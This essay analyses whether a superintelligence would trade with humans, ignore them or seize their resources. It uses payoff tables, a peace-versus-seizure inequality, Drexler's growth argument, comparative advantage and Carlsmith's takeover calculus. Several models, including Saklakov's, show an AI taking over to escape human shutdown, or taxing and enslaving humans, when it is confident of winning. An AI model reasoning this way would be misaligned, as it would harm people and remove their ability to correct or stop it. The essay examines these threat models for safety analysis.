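# Superintelligence and zero-sum conflict between intelligences of unequal capability

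## The claim and the choice a stronger party faces

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. If someone built one, and it had its own goals and the means to act on them, it would have to choose how to deal with people and the land, energy and materials they hold. Some writers think it would have little reason to fight over those things, because it would be capable enough to get what it wanted in other ways. Others think the same capability would let it take what humans have with almost no effort or loss. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, compares the problem to Viking raids on the European coast and the tribute that feudal lords took from their serfs.

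In the main case, the stronger party is a superintelligence and the weaker party is humanity. The capability gap is how far the stronger party exceeds the weaker in what it can plan, make and do.

### The claim

Game theorists call a situation zero-sum, or constant-sum, when whatever one party gains, the other loses. An example is two parties dividing ten mines when each wants as many as it can get and there is nothing else to gain.

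| Outcome | Stronger party | Weaker party |
|---|---|---|
| Even split | 5 | 5 |
| Lopsided split | 9 | 1 |

Every row adds up to ten, so no move from one row to another can please both.

A situation is positive-sum when some outcome leaves every party better off than another available outcome would. Suppose the same two parties can trade ore for machinery, but a grab is still possible.

| Outcome | Stronger party | Weaker party |
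|---|---|---|
| No dealings | 5 | 5 |
| Trade | 8 | 7 |
| Stronger party seizes four mines | 9 | 1 |

The situation is positive-sum because both sides prefer trade to having no dealings. The stronger party still does best by seizing what the weaker party has, which the definition of positive-sum allows.

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes someone better off and no one worse off. Here the stronger party starts mining the Moon.

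| Outcome | Stronger party | Weaker party |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 5 | 5 |
| Moon mines | 50 | 5 |
| More Moon mines, with launches that wreck one mine on Earth | 60 | 4 |

Going from the top row to the middle row is a Pareto improvement, although the weaker party gains nothing. Going from the top row to the bottom row increases the total but is not a Pareto improvement, because one party ends up worse off.

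The claim is that greater capability adds outcomes to tables like these by widening the option space, which is the set of outcomes that an agent, or several agents together, could bring about. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) expect superintelligence to expand the production-possibility frontier (the limit of what an economy can produce) much further and faster than ordinary progress does, eventually to include the resources of outer space. K. Eric Drexler suggests in *AI Prospects* that people who understood such options could find that interests which now look opposed are not. If a wider option space holds more outcomes that suit both sides, fewer disputes are zero-sum.

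In its strongest form, the claim is that a superintelligence would leave people alone even if it cared nothing for them, because its own holdings would dwarf theirs, it might gain by making deals with them, and fighting wastes resources and can go wrong.

If new capability adds outcomes and removes none, then every outcome that both sides already preferred to the present one is still available, and there may be more of them. But new capability also adds outcomes that suit only the stronger party, and it may remove some, such as those in which the weaker party successfully refuses. The LessWrong essay *On visions of a good future for humanity* describes technology as defining the space of possible decisions without forcing any particular choice. We can therefore infer that good outcomes exist, but not which outcome the stronger party will choose.

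### Two objections

One objection is that domination benefits the stronger party if the capability gap is wide enough. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks speakers' arguments about AI risk into chains of reasoning, finds four speakers who argue roughly that a vastly more intelligent entity can model, predict and exploit less intelligent ones, so humans could not control it or negotiate with it. In the mining example, the stronger party considers the row with nine mines and sees that nobody can stop it.

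The other objection is that the capability gap makes the weaker party's fate irrelevant to the stronger. Humans would have nothing worth trading for and would pose no threat worth appeasing, so the stronger party would not consider whether they lived or died. *Why They Disagree* reports a more common chain of reasoning, voiced by twelve speakers, that includes a similar premise that most possible goal structures have no place for humans.

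Domination benefits a superintelligence only if humans have something worth taking, whereas irrelevance suggests that humans hardly matter. Both objections can still hold if a superintelligence wants the land and the power stations but has no use for the people, and that combination would be worse for humanity than either would be alone.

### Intelligence, capability and power

Much of the disagreement comes from using "intelligence", "capability" and "power" interchangeably. Intelligence is skill at learning, reasoning and planning. Capability is what an agent can actually get done, which also takes tools, energy and factories. Power is the ability to get one's way when others resist. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler separates learning from doing by observing that we call children intelligent for what they can learn and adults for what they can do. He also argues that people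 could steer superintelligent-level capability through organised workflows, without building any autonomous agent that pursues its own agenda. If he is right and developers follow that path, there is no stronger party in the relevant sense and the question doesn't arise. The rest of the argument concerns the case where they build such an agent anyway.

It is also unclear how much power greater intelligence brings. Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough for complete world domination. In the second essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligence would have such an advantage if AI progress were very rapid. But he notes that weaker AIs would already have reshaped the world by then, and that it is unclear how much advantage a superintelligence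 would have over large numbers of fast, easily copied systems only somewhat better than humans. This matters because the claim rests mostly on capability, which gives the parties more to make and share, while the domination objection rests on power.

Peace also doesn't guarantee a good outcome. In one of Thompson's models, a single all-powerful AI faces humans who cannot flee or punish it. If the AI is patient, it taxes them instead of taking everything, since people left with nothing would stop producing. There is no fighting, but humans get nothing in return for the tax and have no say in its rate. Thompson acknowledges that the same reasoning covers enslavement. He counts this as avoiding catastrophe, which is fair on his terms, but most people would want a better future.

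### Four courses of action

Thompson's running example is an AI that wants zinc to make paperclips, but humans own the zinc. The AI can trade for it with money, effort or computing power, or seize it, which means taking it without the owners' consent. Seizure includes force, fraud and blackmail. It also includes Thompson's tax, which is seizure at a rate low enough for the supply of zinc to continue.

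The stronger party might instead use what it needs without regard for anyone. An AI could cover farmland with solar panels or warm the oceans with waste heat without wanting anything humans make, or even thinking of humans as opponents. Human losses would be a side effect, as with the wrecked mine above.

Last, the stronger party can deliberately preserve the weaker one, by setting resources aside for humans or steering its projects around them. It might do so because it values them, is curious about them, or may need them later. Humans preserved on the stronger party's terms could have little freedom to govern themselves.

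A superintelligence could mix these courses, buying from some people and robbing others, or trading at first and stopping when trade no longer benefited it. The two sides could also remain at peace by having little contact. A LessWrong post, *Economic Topology ASI and the Separation Equilibrium*, predicts that human and AI economies would gradually separate until it might seem to humans as if superintelligence had never happened. This would work only if the AI's projects stayed out of humanity's way, which separation alone does not guarantee.

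### Why its goals might differ from ours

Misaligned goals conflict with what humans want or give it no weight. Thompson uses the starkest version, an AI that gives no weight to human welfare, and describes two ways developers might build one by accident. They might specify the wrong goal (the outer alignment problem), or they might specify the right one but the system might learn to pursue something else that happened to score well in training (the inner alignment problem). No one can yet reliably read a system's goals from its inner workings, so developers might discover the misalignment only after deployment.

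The worry is that resources and survival help with almost any goal, so even AIs with strange final goals would seek the same things humans want. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) repeats this point and adds that the danger requires only that the AI be trained to behave strategically, not that it be conscious. Drexler accepts the reasoning for systems that persistently pursue unbounded goals, but he denies that highly capable systems must have such goals, which he regards as a product of design choices.

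The question is much easier if the superintelligence is fully aligned. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, represents alignment as an effectively infinite penalty for turning on humans, so almost by definition the AI never does. But this requires the AI to be aligned with humanity as a whole. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that states competing for influence will want AI that serves their own interests, and a system perfectly aligned with one government may not protect the people that government wants to defeat.

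### The peace condition

The choice between leaving humans' holdings alone and seizing them comes down to one inequality. The stronger party does better by keeping the peace when

U(K + g) + v > p·U(W) + (1 − p)·U(L)

The left side is the value of peace. The right side is the value of an attempted seizure, averaged over winning and losing.

| Symbol | Meaning | Effect that proponents of the claim expect from greater capability |
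|---|---|---|
| U | What a given amount of resources is worth to the stronger party | No direct effect, but growth carries it to a range where extra units matter less |
| K | Its own holdings if it leaves humans' holdings alone | A very large rise |
| g | Its gain from trade | A rise, as more kinds of deal become possible |
| v | The value it puts on the weaker party's survival | Little or none, since this depends on its goals |
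| p | Its chance of winning | A rise, which counts against peace |
| W | Its holdings after victory | A rise that nearly matches the rise in K, so the spoils become a sliver of the whole |
| L | Its holdings after defeat | A much smaller rise than in K, so defeat costs more |

An invented example shows how these factors trade off. Suppose the stronger party holds 100 units and humans hold 10. A war would destroy 4, so the stronger party would have 106 if it won. It would have 20 if it lost. Suppose also that it values every unit equally, gains nothing from trade, and places no value on human survival. Seizure is then the better choice if its chance of winning is above about 93%. If trade is worth 3 units, the threshold rises to about 96.5%. At a 99% chance of winning, trade and human survival together must be worth a little over 5 units to the stronger party for peace to be the better choice.

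If victory is certain, there is no trade, and the AI has no regard for human survival, the condition for peace reduces to U(K) > U(W). As long as the AI values having more, even slightly, peace then holds only if the fight would destroy more than it yields, however wealthy the AI already is. An AI that owned a galaxy would still take the Earth if doing so destroyed nothing. If each further unit of wealth is worth less than the last, growth can make the Earth worth so little to the AI that a small chance of failure, or a slight regard for human survival, outweighs the gain. Growth doesn't make trade a stronger reason for peace, because it lowers the value of the gains from trade along with the value of what the AI could seize. If victory is certain and the AI has no regard for human survival, trade keeps the peace only when it brings in more than seizure would, net of what the fight destroys.

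Carlsmith makes almost the same comparison. He weighs an AI's best peaceful option against the odds of a successful takeover, what the AI would win, how much it dislikes failing, and how much it dislikes what it would have to do to take over. The last factor has no symbol of its own above, but it could determine the choice of an AI with scruples about lying or killing. Carlsmith argues that this factor matters less when takeover is easy, since an AI with many routes to power can probably find one that its scruples allow. Fear of failure fades too, which leaves only the prize to weigh against the best peaceful option. He thinks older writing on AI risk relied too heavily on this extreme case. Matthew Barnett, commenting on Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), would object to it for another reason. He argues that taking over the world by violence involves losses,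 which would lower W here even for an AI certain to win.

The condition counts v only in favor of peace, which assumes that seizure means human extinction. If the stronger party can take nearly everything and keep people alive, v appears on both sides and cancels, so an AI that valued human survival could still choose seizure.

It also assumes that the stronger party has secure holdings in peacetime, and an AI that belongs to a company may own nothing. One commenter on the Alignment Forum's copy of *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* guesses that an AI would put close to zero value on its best peaceful alternative, partly because its values would not overlap with ours. Saklakov's model shows how much the security of peace can matter. His AI earns a steady reward and wants nothing that humans own, but at every step there is some chance that humans will switch it off. It can end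 that risk permanently by giving up some reward once to take over, which by assumption always succeeds. For a far-sighted AI that discounts each step by 1% and faces a 1% chance of shutdown per step, cooperating is worth about 50 steps of reward, and taking over is worth 99 minus the reward given up. Taking over is therefore better unless the AI must give up more than about 49 steps of reward. If the chance of shutdown is zero, cooperating is worth 100 steps, so taking over is never better, even if the AI gives up nothing to do it.

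### Near-equals and a wide gap

AIs of similar strength would have reason to make terms, because neither could count on winning and each could do the other serious damage. When the gap in strength is wide, p approaches 1 and the threat of retaliation may vanish, so lessons from evenly matched rivals do not apply unless something else restrains the stronger party. Competition from other AIs can provide some of that restraint. In another of Thompson's models, each AI takes less because humans can move their production to another AI's territory. This restraint depends on the AIs continuing to compete, and Thompson's bleaker models start from cases where they collude or one becomes much stronger than the others.

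The gap in capability also takes time to develop, and humans may act before then. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* points out that nuclear-armed states that believed a takeover was coming would have an interest in striking first, even if they were wrong.

Much of the optimistic case was first made about rivals closer in strength than a superintelligence and humanity. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler argues that the prospect of vastly expanded resources weakens the motive to fight for a larger share, but he is writing about competition among individuals, corporations and nation-states. His argument needs a further step to cover a superintelligence, because a state that grabs too much can expect others to resist it, while a superintelligence might not.

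## How growth in resources changes the value of fighting

In a 2018 talk in London and again in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler argued that when a very large expansion of resources is in prospect, getting a decent share matters much more than getting the biggest share. By "Paretotopian" he means futures that almost everyone would strongly prefer to the present. His argument holds for some goals but not others, and even where it holds, a party that is nearly sure of winning may still fight.

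### Drexler's three cases

Two parties each hold half of a stock of one unit. If the stock can't grow, dividing it is zero-sum.

If the stock grows by half, which takes about 12 years at Drexler's figure of 3.5% a year, both parties can gain. But they still have plenty to fight over, because a party that takes 90% of the new total leaves the other with 0.15, far less than the 0.5 it started with.

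Now suppose the stock grows a thousandfold. At 3.5% a year this would take about 200 years, so nobody plans around it, but Drexler expects AI-driven automation to bring growth of that order within the time horizon of a single decision. A party that takes 90% of the total would then leave the other with 100 units, 200 times its original 0.5. Taking all the growth would be greedier, since it would leave the other party with only that 0.5. After growth of only 50%, however, taking 90% of the total would be greedier than taking all the growth.

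Drexler measures value on a logarithmic scale, so every doubling of resources adds the same value. This is one form of diminishing returns, in which each additional unit is worth less to its holder than the one before.

| | Fixed stock | 50% growth | 1000-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even share | 0.5 | 0.75 | 500 |
| Gain in log utility from today's 0.5 to an even share | 0 | 0.41 | 6.91 |
| Extra gain from taking 90% instead | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
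| What a 90% grab leaves the other party | 0.1 | 0.15 | 100 |

If resources grow by 50%, an even share gives a party 41% of the gain it would get from taking 90%, and this rises to 92% if resources grow 1000-fold. Drexler adds that greed is risky because others will resist a party that tries to take nearly everything. He concludes that the expected gain from trying is negative, and that each party does best to aim for a division the others find reasonably fair.

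On a logarithmic scale, the extra gain from taking 90% of resources instead of half is the same whatever the total, because the change always multiplies a party's holdings by 1.8. Growth makes that gain small only in comparison with the gain that peace would bring.

Drexler acknowledges this in a note. He imagines someone who receives $100,000 a year and could double it, and then the same person choosing between $100 million and $200 million a year. Under logarithmic utility the two doublings are worth the same, yet most people would want the first far more. He takes this to show that the value of an outcome depends on the position from which the chooser judges it. His argument therefore works only if the parties judge the whole expansion from today's position, as one decision. A party that decides step by step will already be rich when it faces the later choices, and may then want another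 doubling as much as it wanted the first.

### How sure of winning a party must be

A worked example shows how much protection growth provides. A party holds 0.5 of 1 today and would hold 500 of 1000 after peaceful growth. If it fights and wins, it gets 90% of the total. If it loses, it keeps 0.05 and misses the growth. Leave out trade and any concern for the other side. The peace condition then gives a minimum chance of winning, above which fighting is the better choice:

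[U(peace) − U(defeat)] ÷ [U(victory) − U(defeat)]

With logarithmic utility and 1000-fold growth, this is ln(500/0.05) ÷ ln(900/0.05), or 9.21 ÷ 9.80, which is about 94%.

| | Logarithmic utility | Linear utility |
|---|---|---|
| No growth | 80% | 53% |
| 50% growth | 82% | 54% |
| 1000-fold growth | 94% | 56% |

Under logarithmic utility, the party needs odds of winning of about 4 to 1 to justify fighting today, and almost 16 to 1 once it expects the growth. The higher requirement is a deterrent to evenly matched rivals. Under linear utility, where every unit of resources is worth the same, growth hardly changes the required odds.

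The effect depends entirely on the assumption that the loser misses the growth. If the loser instead keeps 5% of the enlarged stock, or 50 units, the logarithmic threshold falls back to 80%, where it was with no growth. This is why Drexler's requirement of a single decision matters so much. A party that fights before the growth may lose its share of it, but a party defeated afterward might well keep a small share of a much larger stock, which makes fighting as tempting as it was at the start. A peace that rests only on the promise of growth may therefore end once the growth has arrived.

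A party with a 99% chance of winning fights in every case in the table. Under logarithmic utility, the stock would have to grow by a factor of about 2 × 10²⁴ before the threshold reached 99%. In his talk, Drexler mentions solar-system-scale energy of 10²⁶ watts, roughly five trillion times what humanity uses now. Growth of that size would raise the threshold only to about 98%. Whether a superintelligence could be 99% sure of winning depends on the capability gap, but if it could, the growth Drexler describes would not give it enough reason to avoid fighting.

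The result changes if returns diminish faster than they do on a logarithmic scale, as they do when the value of a holding x is −1/x. A party would then need about a 95% chance of winning to prefer fighting with no growth, and 99.996% with 1000-fold growth, so a party with a 99% chance would fight if it expected no growth but keep the peace if it expected the 1000-fold growth. This happens because no quantity of resources can lift the value above zero, and 500 units already come very close, whereas a logarithm rises without limit. Drexler's $100,000 example also fits a curve of this kind, which suggests that the preference he describes may come from steeply diminishing returns rather than the chooser's viewpoint.

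The example is also unreliable when resources are near zero. If defeat left the party with nothing, logarithmic utility would count the loss as infinite, so only certain victory would justify a fight. An AI that expects humans to delete it if it loses is in roughly that position, but relying on this artifact of the logarithm to keep it peaceful would be rash.

### Wants that growth can and cannot satisfy

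Some wants are satiable, meaning a limited amount fully satisfies them. Suppose an AI wants 100 units to run a research station and has no use for more. Today it has 0.5 units, far short of what it needs, so it would fight if its chance of winning were above 53%. After resources grow 1000-fold, an even share would give it 500 units, so it would have no reason to fight even if it were certain to win.

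Other goals have no such limit. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible, and values the trillionth as much as the first, has linear utility, so growth leaves its threshold near 55%. An AI can also want more without limit but value each addition less, as in the logarithmic case, and it would then take fewer risks to get more.

The value of positional goods, such as rank, depends on how one's holdings compare with other people's. A party that cares only about its share of the total gains nothing from growth, and its threshold stays between 53% and 56% however large the total becomes. Drexler responds that vast wealth can preserve relative positions while making everyone better off. He suggests that billionaires could build starships while the poorest people would have only orbital spacecraft. That might satisfy those already on top, but it doesn't help a party that wants to overtake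 them, because that party can gain rank only if someone else loses it.

Power over others is even harder to provide through growth, and Drexler calls it problematic. It requires somebody to be subordinate, however many mines and factories are built. A party might also want power as a means to other goals. The AI with the research station needs only 100 units, but it may want control over anyone who could take them away or switch it off, and that want can be much larger than the original one. Drexler believes that stable defenses are possible even between parties with very unequal resources, so that one party's wealth need not threaten another's security. He doesn't make the case for this in his article, but it matters because if wealth can be turned into the means of conquest, each party has to worry about its share again, however much it has in absolute terms.

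Information is easier to share, because one party's use of a design or a theorem leaves it available to others. Drexler expects such goods to become more important and to reduce conflict over resources. But an AI that wants to discover theorems still needs computers and electricity, which are scarce like other resources.

### Which wants an AI might have

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued early on that advanced AIs would seek resources whatever their final goals, and called such tendencies "drives". Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, replied that these drives are less dangerous in an AI that could plausibly, but not confidently, threaten humanity. Such an AI is less likely to succeed, so it also has less motive to try. Shulman suggested that developers who could not make AIs robustly safe might still reduce the danger by building ones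 whose demands for resources were easy to satisfy.

*Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, a page in the online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI with many complicated preferences would probably have at least one that more resources could always help satisfy, even if its other preferences were satiable. People, for example, need only so much oxygen, but they also want to keep making the world better, so their wants as a whole are insatiable. Another page in the companion, *Instrumental Convergence*, adds that such an AI would prefer to share the universe with as few other superintelligences as possible, ideally none, because sharing would leave fewer resources for its open-ended preferences.

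This is convincing about what an AI would accept if it risked nothing, but it leaves open how much the AI would risk, because an endless want can also be weak. Suppose our research-station AI values each of its first 100 units at 1 and every unit beyond that at a thousandth as much. With no growth, it fights if its chance of winning is above 53%. With 1000-fold growth, that threshold rises to 99.6%, so it keeps the peace even with a 99% chance of winning. With millionfold growth, the threshold drops to 60%, because an even share is now 500,000 units and those beyond the first 100 are together worth more than the first 100. Growth first makes this AI more cautious and then makes it bolder. Anyone who hopes that abundance will pacify an AI with mixed wants therefore needs to know how strong its open-ended wants are and how large the abundance will get.

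The formal model in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* gives a gloomier prediction. Its agents weigh cooperation against seizure, much as in the peace condition, but they leave humans alone only if they intrinsically value the state of the regions where humans live. An AI that wanted only 100 units and already held them securely would have nothing to gain from those regions, so the prediction is most worrying for AIs that can always use more resources.

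Developers may have some influence over which kind they get. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* points out that some of an AI's unintended wants would take very few resources to satisfy, and that refusing them needlessly makes a cooperative situation adversarial. It proposes satisfying such wants as long as the AI isn't caught behaving dangerously, provided this doesn't make the AI less useful or substantially risk making its misaligned goals more ambitious.

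*Risk-Averse AIs* (Thornley and MacAskill, 2026) goes further and proposes training AIs to have diminishing returns to resources. Whatever its final goals, such an AI would value each extra unit of money or computing power less than the last, and would choose $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing. If it turned out to be misaligned, humans could then pay it not to rebel. The payment needed would depend on how quickly its returns diminished. An AI with linear utility and a 50% chance of taking over would want more than half the universe in the paper's example, but a risk-averse AI would accept much less.

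For example, suppose the AI has logarithmic utility and a failed rebellion leaves it with a ten-thousandth of the universe. If rebellion has a 50% chance of success, the AI prefers any offer above 1% of the universe to rebelling. If the chance is 99%, the offer must be more than 91%. Forethought, the research organization that published the report, accepts that the approach won't work on AIs that are almost certain to succeed. It hopes the approach will work on earlier AIs, whose rebellions could plausibly fail.

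The training also might not last. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Risk-Averse AIs* finds it odd to expect that developers could teach a superintelligence to be risk-averse about filling the universe with paperclips but could not teach it to leave paperclips alone. The reply concedes that reliable risk aversion in a superintelligence may not be achievable, especially in situations far from its training. A chance at the whole Earth would be such a situation, since the training uses sums of money.

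### Power in constant-sum games

A mathematical result in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (Stavrianos, 2021) seems to support the opposite conclusion from Drexler's, since it implies that power becomes scarcer as players become more capable. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner mentored the project.

Stavrianos writes POWER in capitals to distinguish it from the everyday word. A player's POWER is the highest reward it could expect by choosing its best action, averaged over the goals it might have, while the other players keep to their strategies. A player with a lot of POWER could do well at many different goals.

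The result assumes a game in which each player receives a goal at random from a distribution that everyone knows. The players then act once, without seeing one another's choices. The game must also be constant-sum: whatever goals the players receive and whatever they do, their rewards add up to the same number, c. Under those assumptions,

POWER₁ + POWER₂ + … + POWERₙ ≥ c

The two sides are equal exactly when the strategies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that every player is making its best reply to the others. Each player's best available reward is at least the reward it expects, and the expected rewards add up to c. Any excess on the left is therefore the sum of what each player could gain by alone switching to its best reply.

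In chess, for example, c is zero if a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1. Two beginners make so many mistakes that either could win by playing well, so each has POWER close to 1 and their total is near 2. As they improve, the mistakes disappear and the total falls towards zero. Stavrianos connects this with the intuition that agents fight over resources only once they are sufficiently advanced.

Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on the post, objected that by this measure total power is greatest when everyone plays badly, though bad play leaves the group no better off. Turner replied that the measure behaves correctly, because better play gives opponents less to exploit. Both points are sound, and they show that the result implies little about welfare. As play improves, the players' rewards still add up to c, and only their unused opportunities shrink.

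The result doesn't apply to positive-sum situations because its proof depends on the rewards adding up to a constant. Suppose two drivers each get 1 if they choose the same side of the road and 0 if they don't. If both choose at random, neither can expect more than 0.5, so their POWER adds up to 1. If both always drive on the left, it adds up to 2. Both arrangements are Nash equilibria, and drivers capable enough to coordinate could both gain by moving from the first to the second.

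Diminishing returns can break the constant-sum assumption even when the stock of resources is fixed. If a second mine is worth less to its owner than the first, the total value that two parties get from ten mines depends on how the mines are divided. Stavrianos's result requires a constant sum of rewards, which a constant quantity of resources does not guarantee. The condition does hold for two parties who care only about their shares of the total. Shares add up to one however large the stock becomes, so the growth Drexler describes does not make their conflict any less zero-sum.

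A sequel, *Game-theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility* (2021), tries to describe cases between complete opposition and identical interests. It measures misalignment by adding up the reward each player would get in its own favorite outcome, then subtracting the highest total reward possible in any single outcome. In the earlier example of trade in ore and machinery, the stronger party's favorite outcome is seizure, worth 9 to it, and the weaker party's is trade, worth 7. Those add up to 16, and the best total is 15, from trade, so misalignment is only 1. A conflict of interest that is small by this measure can still be a disaster for the weaker party. The sequel leaves open how the measure relates to scarcity of power.

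*Summary of the sequence* describes simulations that apply an extended definition of POWER to pairs of learning agents. Agents with unrelated final goals tended to compete unless the experimenters deliberately aligned those goals. This supports the worry that indifference leads to competition by default, at least in small simulated worlds that the agents cannot enlarge. Turner has since added a warning to his own copy of Stavrianos's post that it treats reward functions as if they specified an AI's goals, which he now considers a serious misconception.

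### Values built for growth

Drexler's argument is about choosing between a peaceful share of resources and a larger one. In a 2025 talk on whether goodness can compete, Carlsmith worries about what happens over a much longer period if some parties care only about growing.

Carlsmith distinguishes this from ordinary wasteful races. If two civilizations rush to colonize space and burn resources they would both rather have kept, both would welcome an agreement to slow down. Capable parties may become good at reaching such agreements, and he is fairly optimistic about that problem.

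Carlsmith's harder problem starts from the strategy-stealing assumption, AI researcher Paul Christiano's idea that an agent with good values can copy whatever works for its rivals and differ only in how it finally uses the resources. On this assumption, an agent that wants happy people can expand just as fast as one that wants paperclips. Carlsmith's counterexample is a "locust-like" agent that wants only to grow and consume as fast as possible. On reaching a galaxy, it might burn all of it to reach the next one 1% sooner. An agent with any other use for the galaxy would not want to copy this, and it could not bargain with the locust to prevent it, because the locust wants the burning itself.

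Even a small difference in growth rates can eventually leave one party with almost everything. If two parties start with equal resources and one grows by 10% per period while the other grows by 9%, the slower party holds about 1% of the total after 500 periods. It is still enormously richer than when it began, which, by Drexler's reasoning, should satisfy it. But its small share becomes dangerous if the total eventually stops growing or the faster party can use its advantage to take the rest.

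The wants that growth satisfies best also put an agent at a competitive disadvantage. An AI that stops expanding at 100 units is easy to live with, but it will soon be tiny beside one that never stops. Carlsmith describes a gradual pressure toward valuing growth for its own sake, since agents that come to do so may outcompete those that value it as a means. Other good qualities can also be handicaps, such as refusing to lie, protecting fragile humans, or stopping to reflect while a rival keeps going.

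The usual remedy is to prevent such values from arising or to stop their holders from gaining power, for example by banning the creation of locust-like agents or limiting expansion into space. Carlsmith finds this frightening because the controls could become tyrannical or end growth and learning, but he still thinks the best futures would need a good deal of such control.

He acknowledges that this is speculative. He chose the locusts because they are the hardest case for the assumption, and real competition may never produce them. Their advantage also depends on the physics of colonizing and fighting over space, which he does not claim to know. One commenter on the transcript thinks there is perhaps an 80% chance that space favors defense, and so expects unrestrained locusts to destroy about 20% of the future's value. If space does favor defense, a slower party can keep the galaxies it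 already holds. Drexler's argument requires this same security between unequal parties.

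## Trade between a superintelligence and humans

In the peace condition, g is what the stronger party gains from trade. A superintelligence could gain from trading with humans even if it could make everything they make with less effort. David Ricardo showed in the early nineteenth century that a country that is better at producing everything can still benefit from trading with one that is worse at everything. People who expect humans and AI to coexist often cite this result. It is correct, but it compares trade with having no dealings at all, not with stealing, which a superintelligence may also be able to do.

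### Comparative advantage

*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2024) explains Ricardo's result with two invented countries, Freedonia and Sylvania, which each want 30 hotdogs and 30 buns. It then argues that the result offers humans little safety.

| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to make 10 hotdogs | 6 | 10 |
| Hours to make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
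| Total hours without trade | 26 | 50 |
| Total hours with trade | 25 | 45 |

Freedonia is faster at making both hotdogs and buns. When the countries trade, Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hotdogs, Sylvania makes 45 hotdogs and no buns, and they swap 30 buns for 15 hotdogs. Each country ends up with the 30 hotdogs and 30 buns it wanted. Compared with making all its own food, Freedonia saves an hour of work and Sylvania saves five.

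This works because the two countries give up different amounts of one food to make the other. Making a hotdog takes Freedonia as long as making 2.25 buns, but takes Sylvania only as long as making 1.5. Sylvania therefore has a comparative advantage in hotdogs, meaning it gives up fewer buns to make each one, even though it is worse at making both foods. The countries trade at two buns per hotdog, but any rate between 1.5 and 2.25 would benefit both.

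If Freedonia became a thousand times faster at both tasks, these ratios would stay the same, so Sylvania would keep its comparative advantage however wide the capability gap became. But the swap that used to save Freedonia an hour would save it only 3.6 seconds, and Freedonia couldn't make up the difference by trading more, because Sylvania has a limited number of hours to sell.

### When taking is an option

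Ricardo's result assumes that each party can keep what it owns and live without the other, so neither would accept a trade that left it worse off than it would be alone. A superintelligence that could take what humans own would have that option as well as trading with them or living without them.

Suppose humans own 100 units of energy. They use it to make goods that the AI values at 8, after subtracting what it pays for them, so trade benefits both sides. But the AI could turn the same energy into goods worth 60. Seizing the energy gains it 52 more than trading does, unless the seizure costs more than 52. For an AI that is certain to win and cares nothing for humans, the peace condition comes down to

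gain from trade + cost of seizure > value of what the AI could make from the seized resources

Trading year after year doesn't solve this problem, because a single seizure can also bring gains every year. If the energy arrives every year, the AI gives up 52 a year by trading, whereas it may bear the losses from a seizure only once. At a discount rate of 5% a year, an endless stream of 52 a year is worth about 1,040 today, so the losses from the seizure would have to exceed that to deter the AI.

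Humans could also lose their freedom even if they used the energy better than the AI did. The AI would then want them to keep working, but it could force them to work instead of paying them, much as Thompson's AI taxes people who cannot flee.

### Horses and colonial land

Yudkowsky makes the same objection with two analogies. When cars arrived, comparative advantage did not save horses from the glue factory, because a horse's work was no longer always worth the price of its hay. He points out that Ricardo's arithmetic assumes everyone's labor continues to exist. It also doesn't imply that Europeans would have gained most by trading peacefully with Native Americans and leaving them their land, since the land may have been worth more to the Europeans than the labor of the people living on it.

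Horses show that a comparative advantage doesn't guarantee earning enough to live on. But they are a poor guide to what happens to anyone who owns property, because horses owned nothing and could not refuse work, and their owners decided how many to breed. Humans would start with land, laws, weapons and legal ownership of the AI.

The colonial case is closer because both sides could bargain. Colonists bought furs, deerskins and some land from Native Americans while also taking land by force. But the colonists wanted farmland that other people already lived on, whereas an AI might be short of something that humans hardly use. The main economic defense of trade starts from that possibility.

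### Scarce computing power

The economist Noah Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, assumes that AI will become better than humans at every task but still thinks most people could have well-paid jobs. His argument is based on opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative that a choice rules out.

Suppose one unit of computing power, or compute, can run an AI doctor for an hour and produce $1,000 of value, while a human doctor produces $200 in the same time. The same unit of compute could produce $2,000 by running an AI engineer, so using it for medicine would give up $1,000 of value. It makes more sense to leave the appointment to the human, even though the AI is five times as good at medicine.

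The argument holds only if some shortage limits AI without limiting people. Smith relies on compute because AI needs it and humans don't. Energy would not work, because humans need it too. He concedes that if people could make more compute simply by using more energy, it might make economic sense to starve humans to run more AI. In his account, horses lost a similar competition. Their feed had become cheaper, but they also needed urban land and human care, and both had more profitable uses once there were cars.

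The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein apply the argument to an AI with its own goals. In their example from *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), an AI wants to discover as many prime numbers as possible and is better than humans at every job needed to keep itself running. It can copy itself, so it is unlikely to run short of time, but it may run short of chips or energy.

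If a superintelligence that wants to find primes is short of chips, it would rather hire people to look after its servers than use chip time to steer a maintenance robot, because it could spend that time finding primes. It would pay them with something that takes little chip time to produce, such as a vaccine formula. If it is short of energy, it will do the maintenance itself, because a human would use more energy on the same job. It would also have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and leave humans to starve.

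Salib and Goldstein conclude that trade in human labor can last, however intelligent the AI becomes, if the AI meets two conditions: it is short of a resource that human workers use little of, and it always has a valuable use for more of that resource. Their AI meets the second condition because its search for primes never ends. The AI with a research station in the previous section would stop meeting it once it had all the compute it could use, but it would then also have less reason to seize anything.

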